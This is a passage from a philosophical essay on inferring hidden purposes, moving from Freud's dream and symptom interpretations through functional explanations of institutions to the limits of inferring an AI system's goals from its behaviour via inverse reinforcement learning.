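After eating anchovies, Freud often dreamt that he was drinking delicious cool water, and then woke up thirsty. It would be strange to deny that his thirst produced the dream. Hopkins cites an experiment that supports this. Volunteers reported more water in their dreams, including lakes and snow, when they went to bed after a salty meal and 24 hours without water than when they had drunk as much as they liked. Those who dreamt of eating and drinking also drank less the next morning and said they were less thirsty.

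The first result is exactly the comparison Grünbaum asks for, with thirst as *X* and watery dreams as *Y*. The second is weaker evidence that dreams pacify wishes, because the people who dreamt of drinking may have been less thirsty to begin with.

Most of Freud's dreams were harder to interpret. In the one that opens his book on dreams, his patient Irma has a physical illness, which his colleague Otto has caused with a careless injection. The day before, Otto had told him that Irma was better but not quite well. Freud took this as a reproach and stayed up writing her case history to justify himself. In the dream her pains are Otto's fault and not Freud's, since Freud treated only psychological illness. Freud inferred that he had wished for Irma to be physically ill, a wish that embarrassed him. Spending the evening on her case explains why he dreamt about her, but not why the dream repeatedly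 shifts blame from him to others. His wish to be innocent is a plausible explanation for that.

Hopkins and Grünbaum disagree less than they appear to. Grünbaum claims only that likeness is not enough. Hopkins adds the background knowledge that desires shape what they cause, which plays the same role as the tourist's knowledge of sand and wind. We have good evidence that desires shape ordinary actions in this way, and some evidence that they shape simple dreams. Hopkins and Grünbaum still disagree about whether they also shape symptoms.

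### Whether symptoms fit the patterns

The shorter pattern fits Lanzer's obsession better than the longer one, since he only imagined his father's torture and did nothing to bring it about. On Freud's account, Lanzer wished that rats would torture his father and then imagined them doing so, which should have pacified the wish. But the thought tormented him and kept coming back. Hopkins allows that imagining may pacify a wish only partly or briefly, and this is true of daydreams too. However, if any amount of relief counts, even relief that no one can detect, the last step of the pattern no longer helps to test the interpretation.

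A wish that rats will torture one's father has the same content as a fear that they will. Lanzer could have had the same thought if he had been terrified for his father and felt no hostility toward him. So the match in content does not show which attitude produced the thought. This problem doesn't arise for Freud's thirst dream, because we know independently that thirsty people want to drink and do not dread it. For Lanzer, we need some other evidence of hostility.

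Frank Cioffi raised a related objection in the London Review of Books in 1983, when he reviewed a collection that Hopkins had edited with the philosopher Richard Wollheim. He asked what a "wish-fulfilling representation" could possibly be in the case of depression or anxiety, the two most common neurotic symptoms. Hopkins replied in a letter that these can be reactions to such a representation. A man who imagines harm to someone he loves, because part of him wishes it, may well become anxious or depressed. This is a reasonable account of how hostility could cause anxiety, but it makes the anxiety a by-product. The anxiety does not fulfil the wish, and the patient does not feel it in order to achieve anything.

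Anna O.'s refusal is at least an action, so we can try the longer pattern on it. If her hidden desire was to avoid drinking from a glass she found disgusting, she satisfied it each time she pushed the glass away, but this does not explain why a clean glass disgusted her. If her desire was to show her companion the disgust she had hidden, then either she had done so with the first refusal or she was showing it to the wrong people. Neither explains why she kept refusing for so long while she was desperate for water.

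Grünbaum makes a similar point in *Does Freudian Theory Resolve “The Paradoxes of Irrationality”?* (2012). As in Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a belief as well as a desire. Freud tells of a young man who left the word *aliquis* out of a line of Virgil, and attributes the slip to the man's fear that his mistress was pregnant. Grünbaum finds no evidence that the man believed, even unconsciously and foolishly, that forgetting a Latin word would keep her from being pregnant. The fear might have caused the slip, but the man did not forget the word in order to avoid a child.

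The legal philosopher Michael Moore said much the same of dreams. He thought that wishes cause them, but that nobody produces a dream for a reason. Even Wollheim, who defended Freud against Grünbaum, accepted that some of the conduct Freud explained is hard to see as action based on a desire and a belief. Hopkins's shorter pattern is compatible with these views because it requires no belief about means, but for the same reason it doesn't establish that a dream or a symptom has a goal. Thirst could cause a dream of drinking, and the dream could ease the thirst for a while, without the sleeper having dreamt it for that purpose. Easing thirst might still be a function of such dreams if they persist because they let people stay asleep, but this would need separate evidence.

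A symptom can seem more like an ordinary action if the interpreter attributes it to a different desire. Freud thought that paranoia came from repressed homosexual wishes, and Grünbaum pointed out that a man has no reason to expect delusions of persecution to satisfy such wishes. The philosopher Marcia Cavell answered that on Freud's later theory the delusions satisfy a different wish, to avoid acknowledging the homosexual one and so escape anxiety. This purpose is more intelligible, but an interpreter who can switch to a second wish when the first does not fit needs some evidence for the second besides the delusions. Grünbaum denies that Freud had good evidence for either wish.

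### The officer's story

Cioffi thought the Rat Man's fear had a much simpler explanation. Lanzer feared that his loved ones would suffer exactly the torture an officer had described to him the day before. Freud nevertheless looked for the source of this fear in infancy. Besides the beating, he brought in a childish belief that babies are born through the anus, which Lanzer's mind had supposedly reversed, so that babies coming out became rats going in. Cioffi considered this gratuitous. The symptom's resemblance to both a beating for biting and a theory of birth also supports Grünbaum's complaint that an imaginative analyst can find an affinity between almost any two experiences.

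Hopkins replied that Cioffi had explained the wrong thing. Freud wanted to know why the thought of this torture happening to people Lanzer loved became a disabling obsession, and hearing the story does not explain that. Hopkins pointed to Lanzer's own reports. As a child, Lanzer had thought that his wish to see girls naked might cause his father to die. When he first had sex, it occurred to him that one might murder one's father for such a feeling.

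Each of them is right about part of the case. By Hopkins's own standard, that a closer match makes a better explanation, the officer's story explains the content of the fear far better than the bite does. It doesn't explain why the fear attached itself to Lanzer's father or why it lasted. Hostility might explain both, and Lanzer's remark about murder is better evidence of hostility than anything about rats. But a man prone to obsessive fears might also fasten on the most horrible thing he has heard and apply it to the people he least wants to lose. Lanzer's childhood fear for his father fits this explanation as well as it fits Freud's, and if this explanation is right, his obsession has no purpose.

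Cioffi did not object in principle to inferring motives from content. In a joke he mentions, a nervous vicar has to introduce a Mrs Schlitt and calls her Mrs Pliss. We can all see how he got from one name to the other, because the route is short and we can imagine taking it ourselves. The route from the officer's words to Lanzer's great fear, as Freud describes it, runs through so many associations that we can't be as confident about it as we are about the vicar's.

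In some of Freud's cases, the symptom does have many points of resemblance to the event said to explain it. One woman felt compelled to run into a room with a stained tablecloth and ring for the maid. On her wedding night her impotent husband had kept running into her room, and in the morning he had poured red ink on the sheets so that the maid would not think less of him. Fritz Schmidl, a writer on psychoanalysis, argued that such a close fit was enough to connect the symptom to the wedding night. Cioffi wondered whether Freud had connected the events or only his own descriptions of them, since Freud himself chose the word "ran" for both people. This is a fair worry about any argument from likeness. A good check would be to ask people who do not know the theory to match separate accounts of several symptoms and several wedding nights.

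### Errors in reading motives

*Inferring Motives in Psychology and Psychoanalysis* (Lacewing, 2012) argues that if psychoanalysts extend the ordinary way of inferring motives, they also inherit its faults. Lacewing judges that Hopkins defeats Grünbaum's objection as Grünbaum stated it, because we can infer motives from content without the kind of comparison Grünbaum demands. But work in social psychology raises a further challenge by casting doubt on the reliability of these everyday inferences. Lacewing thinks that some kinds of psychoanalytic inference survive this challenge, but that Hopkins's methods cannot justify others, including the ones Grünbaum attacked.

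In the 1960s the American psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman showed students drawings of people, each with a note of the symptoms of the patient who had supposedly drawn it. They had paired the drawings and symptoms so that there was no correlation between them. The students still reported that suspicious patients tended to draw unusual eyes, as many clinicians also believed. People associate suspicion with watchful eyes, and this thematic affinity was enough to make the students see a correlation that was not there, even though they had all the cases in front of them.

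The other experiment concerns Hopkins's check, which relies on people usually being able to say what their own motives are. In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied that it had played any part when the researchers suggested it. An onlooker would probably have explained the choice by the quality of the stockings too. A person's own account may therefore agree with an observer's only because both rely on the same ideas about why people do things.

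Everyday motive-reading is still useful despite these two results. When someone walks to a tap with a glass, we are seldom wrong to think they want water, and we find out quickly if we are. Errors are likely to be worst when the motive is hidden, feedback is slow and a vivid resemblance suggests an answer. All three conditions hold for the inference from Lanzer's bite to his obsession. Analysis carries the further risk that a patient who has heard an interpretation will start to remember and describe his life in ways that fit it.

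### Single cases

In 1994 Grünbaum debated Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel discussed earlier) in The New York Review of Books. Both accepted that psychoanalytic explanations are causal and need evidence, but they disagreed about whether a single case could provide that evidence.

Nagel's example was an elderly man who fell asleep whenever he heard stock-market reports on the radio. The man had inherited money, felt uneasy about it, and lived as a private scholar on the edge of the academic world. A psychiatrist suggested that falling asleep expressed difficult feelings about the man's father. The man then remembered that his father had told him, more than fifty years earlier, to listen to such reports. Nagel thought the memory fell into place like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle and that no other explanation was credible.

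Grünbaum proposed boredom as the explanation. He added that the psychiatrist might have put the idea into the man's head, and that Nagel had not said whether the man stopped falling asleep once he remembered his father's instruction. Nagel replied that what the psychiatrist already knew about the man's attitude to his wealth gave him a good reason to propose the idea. He also thought that Grünbaum used suggestion as an all-purpose alternative explanation, and would have credited it with a cure if there had been one.

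This example reflects a disagreement between Grünbaum and Nagel about the direction of evidence. Grünbaum held that even the commonplace claim that insults make people angry needs evidence that people are angry more often when they have been insulted than when they have not. Nagel thought that we understand a particular person by making sense of his beliefs, desires and feelings as a whole, and that countless everyday successes justify this method. In his view, Freud extended the method to conduct that had seemed senseless. General theories of repression must therefore get their support from particular cases, and Nagel thought it would not matter much if many of Freud's generalisations were false.

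Grünbaum asked whose sense of what fits should decide. Freud traced neuroses to conflicts over sex and aggression, while later schools of analysts blamed poor mothering or a damaged sense of self, and each found that its own explanations made sense of its patients. Nagel admitted that he was in no position to judge between the schools. If analysts with rival theories can all make the same patient intelligible, one analyst's success in doing so is weak evidence that she has found the cause.

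Howard Shevrin, a psychologist who joined the exchange, described an attempt to get a different kind of evidence. Psychoanalysts selected words their patients had used that the analysts believed came from the unconscious causes of a phobia or similar symptom. Shevrin's team then showed the patients these words, sometimes too briefly for them to be aware of seeing anything. The patients' brain responses grouped the words together only when the patients were unaware of seeing them. If the finding holds up, it is evidence that a hidden association exists now, whatever produced it, but it does not show that the association causes the symptom.

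A single case can also be tested more thoroughly than either Nagel or Grünbaum suggested. Grünbaum's own dream examples compare different days in one person's life, and one could compare the old man's evenings in the same way. If he also fell asleep during equally dull reports on shipping or the weather, boredom would be the better explanation. If he stayed awake for those but fell asleep when a visitor began a lively conversation about investments, the subject of money would seem to matter. The psychiatrist would still have to separate the man's feelings about money from his feelings about his father, perhaps by seeing what happened when his father's other interests came up.

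Such comparisons could provide good evidence of what now sends the man to sleep, without requiring anyone to know about his youth. It is harder to find out whether the sleeping began with his father's instruction, because nobody can rerun his youth without it. An old letter might prove that his father gave the instruction, but to learn whether it had this effect, one would have to look at other sons, including some whose fathers never mentioned the stock market.

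## Purposes of institutions when no mechanism is known

People also suspect institutions of having hidden purposes, although an institution has no mind of its own in which to hide them. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, offered a maxim for such cases: "the purpose of a system is what it does". On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes a reader who prefers a negative version, that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Another reader explains that Beer's clients used to defend failing systems by repeating what the systems were meant to achieve, and that the maxim was a good reply.

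Donella Meadows, an American systems scientist, gave similar advice. She thought the best way to work out a system's purpose is to watch it for a while and deduce the purpose "from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals". This is weaker than Beer's maxim, which, taken literally, identifies a system's purpose with its results, so that no system could ever fail at its purpose. Meadows only describes how to discover a purpose. Someone who follows her advice may watch a hospital lose a third of its cancer patients and still conclude, from what the doctors do all day, that the hospital is there to cure them.

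### Buses, spies and civil servants

The New York bus system carries passengers and emits a lot of carbon dioxide. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares it with an imaginary government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide through a vast network of pipes, along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. Both systems move people and emit carbon dioxide, but only the bus system is for transport. Most people know what buses are for without knowing how much carbon dioxide they emit, so the amounts may not explain the difference.

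His other main example is Iran's intelligence agency, which has repeatedly failed to stop Israel from infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear programme. If Beer's maxim is right, stopping Israel cannot be the agency's purpose. But assuming that it is lets us predict that the agency will question security staff to find spies and try to intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, we would have no reason to expect espionage rather than any other activity. His argument is close to Dennett's, since he attributes an aim to the agency because doing so improves our predictions.

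Alexander also considers how a cancer hospital that cures 66 per cent of its patients would respond to proposals. Its managers would probably accept a cheap and easy way to cure more. If the rate was about to reach 70 per cent and someone suggested bringing it back down by getting a doctor to relapse into alcoholism, they would fire the person who suggested it. So the hospital aims to cure as many patients as it can afford to, not 66 per cent of them.

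These examples refute the maxim as a general claim, but some institutions may still be easier to understand from their results than from their stated aims. Aashish Reddy, one of Alexander's readers, suggested the British Civil Service. He agreed that hospitals and armies often fail because their tasks are hard, but argued that the Civil Service is slow because it rewards caution. Its members may have the goal of delivering rapid change, but Reddy thought its purpose was "best approximated by what it does". Alexander answered that "goal" and "purpose" mean the same thing, and that we can say the Civil Service aims at rapid change but perverse incentives lead it to prevent change.

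Aashish Reddy develops his view in a longer reply, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. He argues that goals are mental states of individuals, whereas purposes belong to systems. A dictator may control a state so completely that its purpose is whatever he wants. But in most large institutions the founders, the present leaders and the staff want different things, and perhaps nobody wants the average of these. Reddy would therefore infer the "implicit justification for the system's continued existence" from the outcomes the system reliably produces.

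Alexander recognizes that goals can conflict, but he draws a different lesson. In San Francisco, as he understands it, some groups build shelters for homeless people and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. The conflict prolongs homelessness, although neither side wants that. He thinks we understand the situation less well if we treat all the groups as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness.

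Part of this dispute is about words. Alexander is talking about goals, while Reddy's "purpose" is closer to a function. Reddy rightly points out that a bird's wings are for flying although nobody designed them, but flying also helped to keep wings in existence. If Civil Service officials lose promotions for their mistakes but not for delays, that explains why they are cautious, but not why the promotion rules are like that. The rules are for caution, in the sense that wings are for flying, only if the caution somehow helps to keep the rules in place.

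Showing that someone benefits from what an institution does is not enough to show that the benefit is its purpose. Several of Alexander's readers cited Pournelle's Iron Law, which they took to mean that an organisation set up to solve a problem acquires an interest in prolonging it. Alexander replies by asking whether a city would have fewer fires if it abolished its fire department. It would surely have more, but this shows only that the department prevents more fires than it allows. The department could still be neglecting fire safety to protect its budget, and to establish that, we would have to find out whether the budget has anything to do with the neglect.

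### Elster's conditions

Social scientists had argued about this missing link decades earlier, in a debate over Marx. The main opponents were the social scientist Jon Elster and the philosopher G. A. Cohen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) names both as founders of a movement that studied Marxist questions with the methods of mainstream philosophy and social science. Cohen read Marx as claiming that a society has a certain economic structure, including its pattern of ownership, *because* that structure promotes the development of its productive forces, such as tools and skills. This is a functional explanation, which explains something by one of its effects.

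Elster thought such explanations were too easy to invent. The University of Wisconsin's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of student memos with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, summarises one of his complaints. A Marxist can say that a government policy serves individual capitalists' profits. If it doesn't, she can say it serves the capitalist class, which sometimes has to restrain its greedier members. If it hurts the whole class, she can say it serves capitalism itself by making the state look impartial. Since every policy fits one of these descriptions, no policy could count against the theory.

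In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster listed five conditions that an effect must meet before it can explain a practice in this way. Suppose that a government department requires five officials to sign every decision, and that as a result nobody can blame any one of them when a decision turns out badly. The protection from blame explains the rule only if:

1. The rule really does protect officials from blame.
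2. The protection benefits some group, in this case the senior officials.
3. The people who maintain the rule do not intend it to have this effect.
4. The senior officials do not recognise that they owe their protection to the rule.
5. The protection keeps the rule going through a causal feedback loop that passes through the senior officials.

Elster included the third and fourth conditions to set aside deliberate purposes. If the officials adopted the rule to escape blame, their intention explains it, even if the rule protected nobody. Wright notes in his comments for the University of Wisconsin course that the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe counted explanations by expected effects as functional too, whereas Elster reserved the term for explanations by actual effects.

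Functional explanations usually leave out the fifth condition, but we can imagine how the signature rule might meet it. Officials who sign alone lose their jobs when something goes wrong. Those who sign in groups of five stay on, get promoted, and run their next departments the same way. After thirty years nearly every department requires five signatures, and everyone sincerely believes the rule exists to prevent fraud. The first department may even have adopted it for that reason, in which case the feedback explains why the rule lasted and spread, but not why it began.

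Elster accepted explanations of this kind for firms in a competitive market. A firm that happens to find a cheaper way of working is more likely to survive, whether or not its managers know why. Wright adds that this mechanism still works through the choices of managers, buyers and sellers, although they need not have chosen the cheaper method to increase profit. But Elster thought few social practices undergo anything like natural selection.

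He also argued that feedback works only through effects that have already occurred, so it cannot explain a policy by benefits in the distant future. Suppose a policy harms capitalists now and will help them in twenty years. If the state depends on their support, the harm should end the policy long before the benefit arrives. People can accept a loss now for a later gain, but only because they can plan. A Marxist who explains the policy by its long-term benefits therefore needs evidence that someone planned it.

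### Cohen's consequence laws

Cohen, in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), defended functional explanations that do not identify any feedback. He thought they could rest on what he called a *consequence law*, which has roughly this form:

If it is true that *X* would bring about *Y*, then *X* comes about.

In the example, the law would be that if requiring five signatures would protect a department's officials from blame, the department comes to require them. Like Larry Wright's definitions, this law involves no backward causation, because it is true beforehand that the rule *would* protect the officials.

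Suppose an investigator has good evidence for this law and knows that, before a certain department adopted the rule, the rule would have protected its officials. She does not know how this led the department to adopt it. By Elster's standard, she has not yet explained why the department requires five signatures. By Cohen's, she has explained why it does, but not how the rule's usefulness led to its adoption.

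Cohen's favourite precedent was Darwin. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in February 1980, he pointed out that people explained the useful features of animals by their usefulness before anyone knew of natural selection. Before Darwin discovered the mechanism, he too believed that organisms have such features because they are useful. Cohen held that the discovery vindicated the earlier explanations. On this view, Marx's failure to describe a mechanism does not show that his theory was unscientific, though Cohen agreed that it left a gap and tried to fill it.

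The philosopher Peter Singer, whose review had prompted the letter, replied that Darwin's theory removes any need to talk about the function of a giraffe's neck or its "value to the species". The theory requires only that differences in neck length affected how well earlier giraffes survived and reproduced. This is a good objection to the phrase "value to the species" but a weaker one to Cohen's main point, because explaining long necks by what they did for earlier giraffes is still explaining them by their effects.

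Cohen's precedent has a different weakness. It shows that people can believe a true functional explanation before they know the mechanism, but not that their evidence justified the belief. Many of them thought God had designed giraffes, so they had a mechanism in mind, but the wrong one. Aspirin is a better precedent. For decades before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works, doctors had good reason to believe that it relieved pain. However, they could test it by giving it to some patients and not others, which is much harder to do with the rules of government departments.

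### Testing a consequence law

According to one of the memos from the University of Wisconsin, Cohen proposed testing functional claims by looking for "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances". The investigator therefore needs more than one department with five signatures. She has to compare departments in which the rule would protect officials with departments in which it would not, which is the kind of comparison Grünbaum demanded of psychoanalysts. This is difficult because she has to judge what the rule would do in departments that have never tried it.

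The student who wrote the memo worried that such a search would turn up correlations produced by some other cause. She recalled a cereal advertisement that cited better school results among children who ate breakfast, when social class explained the difference. Wright replied that the advertisement claimed only that breakfast improves school results, while a functional explanation would add that children eat breakfast *because* it improves their results. Both claims are causal, and a common cause can make either one look true when it is false.

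The following figures are invented. In 100 departments, journalists watch closely and look for someone to blame, so the rule would protect officials. In another 100, nobody outside notices mistakes, so the rule would make no difference. The table shows how many departments require five signatures.

| | Rule would protect officials | Rule would make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Large departments | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
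| Small departments | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All departments | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The difference in the bottom row, which seems to support Cohen's law at least as a tendency, disappears among departments of the same size. Overall, departments in which the rule would protect officials are more than twice as likely to have it. If auditors insist on five signatures wherever the budget is large, and journalists also take more interest in large departments, then size explains both why departments have the rule and why it would protect their officials. In that case the rule does protect officials, but departments don't have it for that reason.

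Cohen could reply that this calls for a proper comparison, not a mechanism. If 80 per cent of the large departments under scrutiny had the rule but only 40 per cent of the other large departments did, size could not account for the difference. However, the investigator can only allow for the common causes she has thought of, and knowing something about how departments get their rules would help her think of the auditors. A mechanism like the one about officials who sign in fives and get promoted is easy to make up, so it would support the explanation only if someone checked it, for instance in personnel records.

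Even a true law could mislead her about a particular department. Perhaps departments tend to adopt the rule when it would protect their officials, but a minister imposed it on this one after a theft, before the usual process had begun. The department would still fit the law, but the law would not explain how the department came to have the rule.

### Whether a mechanism exists and whether anyone knows it

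The economist John Roemer, the movement's third founder, describes the disagreement between Elster and Cohen in his introduction to a collection of its members' essays, *Analytical Marxism* (1986). He says both thought it important to base the mechanisms of historical change in the rational behaviour of individuals, but they differed over whether one must understand those mechanisms before one can count an event as explained. In *Reply to comments*, Elster (1983) likewise traces the disagreement to Cohen's view that "we can dispense with knowledge of the mechanism altogether".

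Cohen can therefore accept the explanatory claim. If something connects the protection of officials with the survival of the signature rule, the rule exists partly because it protects them, even if nobody ever discovers the connection. Without such a connection, the rule does not exist for the sake of protecting officials, however closely the two go together. Elster's demand for a known mechanism is best understood as a demand about evidence. It is reasonable where other evidence is poor, as it often is with institutions, but too strict as a general requirement.

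An investigator can sometimes get good evidence that an effect sustains a practice without knowing how. Suppose a new law makes everyone who signs a bad decision fully liable for it, so that five signatures no longer protect anyone. At first the law covers only half the departments, chosen by lot. If those departments drop the five-signature rule much more often than the others, protection from blame was probably helping to keep it in place. If they keep it, protection may never have mattered, or it may have worked through promotions, in which case the rule could take a generation to disappear. The investigator would need to know something about the mechanism to decide how long to wait.

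## How far behaviour alone determines a goal

An engineer can run a trained system thousands of times and record what it does. Suppose she knew what it would do in every situation, but didn't know who made it or how, and couldn't look inside it. Computer scientists have found that she could conclude very little about its goal without further assumptions.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward, and *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward from the behaviour. It looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number, for which the observed policy would be the best possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed three ways of doing this. They hoped it could help machines learn skills from experts and reveal what a natural system is optimising.

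They began by working out which reward functions fit a given policy, and there are always many. Let *R*(*s*) be the reward in state *s*, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The value of being in *s* and following the policy from there is

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ × (the average *V* of the next state)

Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy is optimal exactly when its action in every state leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. If the reward is 1 in every state and the discount factor γ is 0.9, every state has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Since every action then leads to a state worth 10, every policy is optimal, and a constant reward fits anything a system could do.

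Other rewards fit the behaviour for less trivial reasons. The warehouse robot that steers towards red parcels could have a reward of 1 or 50 for reaching a red parcel. If all the urgent orders are red, it could instead have a reward for reaching urgent orders. The size of the reward makes no difference to what the robot prefers, but whether the reward is for red parcels or urgent orders does. The engineer can find out which it is by wrapping an urgent order in blue and seeing whether the robot steers towards it, as long as she can assume that the robot always does what is best for its goal.

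No experiment of this kind excludes the constant reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, explains that researchers usually exclude it by adding a second requirement, such as that the observed policy outperform other policies by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to find a system's goal if it has one, but the constant reward could be the right answer for a system that always turns left and is indifferent to everything.

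### Planners and rewards

People and machines often fail to do what is best for their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for this by describing a person with a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, and turns any reward function into a policy, so the person's policy is *p*(*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knows this policy perfectly can infer *R* from it.

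On day 25 the student goes to a party instead of staying in to write. At least three pairs of planner and reward produce this choice.

| Planner | Reward for the party | Reward for writing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: does whatever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Party |
| Minimiser: does whatever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Party |
| Fixed habit: goes to the party whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Party |

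A student who goes to parties instead of writing could have any of several goals, or none. He could be a maximiser who likes parties, a minimiser who would rather write but reliably does what he wants least, or someone with a fixed habit who wants nothing. He could also be Alexander's student, who wants the grade more than the party but has a planner that discounts the future steeply, or the self-help guru's student, who wants to fail and has a planner that works perfectly.

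Further observation can exclude particular pairs. If the student writes his papers early in courses his father has not heard of, he doesn't have a fixed habit of going to every party. But the engineer could always construct new pairs of the same three types. For the maximiser, she assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the student does in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the minimiser, she reverses the signs, and for the fixed habit, she lists what he does. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, so the student's behaviour never excludes a reward function.

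Whether the student is a maximiser or a minimiser matters to anyone who wants to help him, so the two descriptions are not interchangeable in the way that a depth of 10 metres and a height of −10 metres are. A friend who thinks he is a maximiser will send him invitations, while one who thinks he is a minimiser will lock him in with his laptop. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function by which the result falls short of the best by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall.

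### Why the simplest pair is not the reasonable one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a reasonable account of the student, including his tastes and his discount rate, is 1,000 lines long. We can run it to predict what he will do, so a program for his behaviour need not be much longer. A few extra lines turn that into a program for the fixed habit ("do this, whatever the rewards") or the maximiser ("the reward is 1 for doing this"). The same argument applies to any other account that fits, so these empty pairs are always among the simplest.

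Simplicity also fails to distinguish what the student wants from what he wants least. We can take any reasonable account of him, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it again, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. The program for this opposite account is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the reasonable account is more complex than the empty ones, but they argue for this without proving it. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that predicts people's offers needs only the offers, but an account of what they want must also specify how much of each offer was due to the digits. Different judges would divide the offers differently, so the division seems to be extra information.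 The argument depends partly on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the reasonable account was one character long, though they would have to know that account to do so.

An assumption about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong would help. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share some of them, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they sometimes make mistakes but are more likely to choose an action the better it is for them. This assumption excludes the minimiser. It also makes the fixed habit unlikely, since someone who cared equally about parties and writing would choose each about half the time.

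Assuming noisy rationality gives the wrong answer when mistakes are systematic. If the student starts every one of his forty papers at midnight, his delays don't look like occasional slips, and anyone using the method will conclude that he doesn't mind the grades. Some researchers instead provide a list of possible biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, and infer a person's biases and preferences together, which works only if the list includes the right biases. Dennett's intentional stance also relies on a normative assumption, that the system is rational.

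Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the student's policy doesn't determine what he wants, but there may still be a fact about what he wants. The result therefore doesn't support the constitutive claim or the view that the missing information must come from his past.

### Beliefs and desires

An example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows where else the information could come from. Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

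A poker player who calls Bob's bet may want to win his money and judge from the odds that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her desires and her beliefs about who will win are both opposite in the two cases, so they lead to the same call. Watching her play when she knows what Bob holds could reveal more about her desire, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on it.

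Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is less than half. Reading the program would show which Alice was playing, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it. That would be evidence about the present cause of her call, and the reader would not need to know how Alice got the program.

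Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the case in which the observer knows what the system wants but not everything it believes. They ask what she can predict about its behaviour in a new environment, on these assumptions:

- The system acts as though it had a model of what causes what.
- It makes whatever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model.
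- The observer can see how much utility each outcome has for the system.
- The system is *grounded*, meaning that its model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it learned.

Their example is an AI system that chooses treatments and aims to make as many patients well as possible. It has two treatments, A and B. In the original hospital, two of every five patients have normal blood pressure. A works for both of them, while B works for one. Each treatment works for one of the other three. The system now moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure normal. Will it choose A or B?

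A may not be the better treatment, even though it did better among patients with normal blood pressure, because something unmeasured, such as general fitness, may affect both a patient's blood pressure and how well the treatments work. Nobody has seen how the other three patients respond once a drug has made their blood pressure normal. The system may believe that A would then work for two of them and B for none, which makes A better overall by four patients to one. Or it may believe that A would work for none and B for all three, which makes B better by four to two. Both beliefs are consistent with everything that happened in the original hospital.

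The record does impose some limits. At worst A works for two patients in five and B for four, and at best A works for all five and B for one. Measured as a difference between success rates, the advantage the system sees in A must therefore be between −0.4 and 0.8. Without the record it could be anywhere between −1 and 1. In this example, the lower limit is

(share with normal blood pressure for whom A works) − (share with normal blood pressure for whom B works) − (share whose blood pressure was not normal)

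or 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6. Since the advantage could be negative or positive, the observer cannot predict the choice.

She can predict the system's choice if more of the original patients resemble the new ones. Suppose eight in ten already had normal blood pressure, and A worked for all eight but B for only two of them. In the new clinic, A will work for at least eight patients in ten and B for at most four, so the system will choose A whatever it believes about the remaining two. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no record could rule out either treatment if all anyone knows about the new clinic is that something about blood pressure will be different.

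These predictions also depend on knowing the goal. The system may have learned to pursue a version of health that only partly matches the one the hospital measures. Bellot and colleagues show that without any assumption about how the two are related, the observer can no longer rule out any choice. If a patient who is well by the hospital's measure is also well by the system's at least 90 per cent of the time, the lower limit in the five-patient example falls from −0.4 to −0.64. One reason to expect such a match is that developers judged the system by the hospital's measure in training, and it did well by pursuing its own version of health. But this reason comes from the training history, which the engineer with only a record of behaviour doesn't have.

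### Measuring goal-directedness

The engineer might ask Dennett's less ambitious question of how well a proposed goal predicts what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to express the answer as a number.

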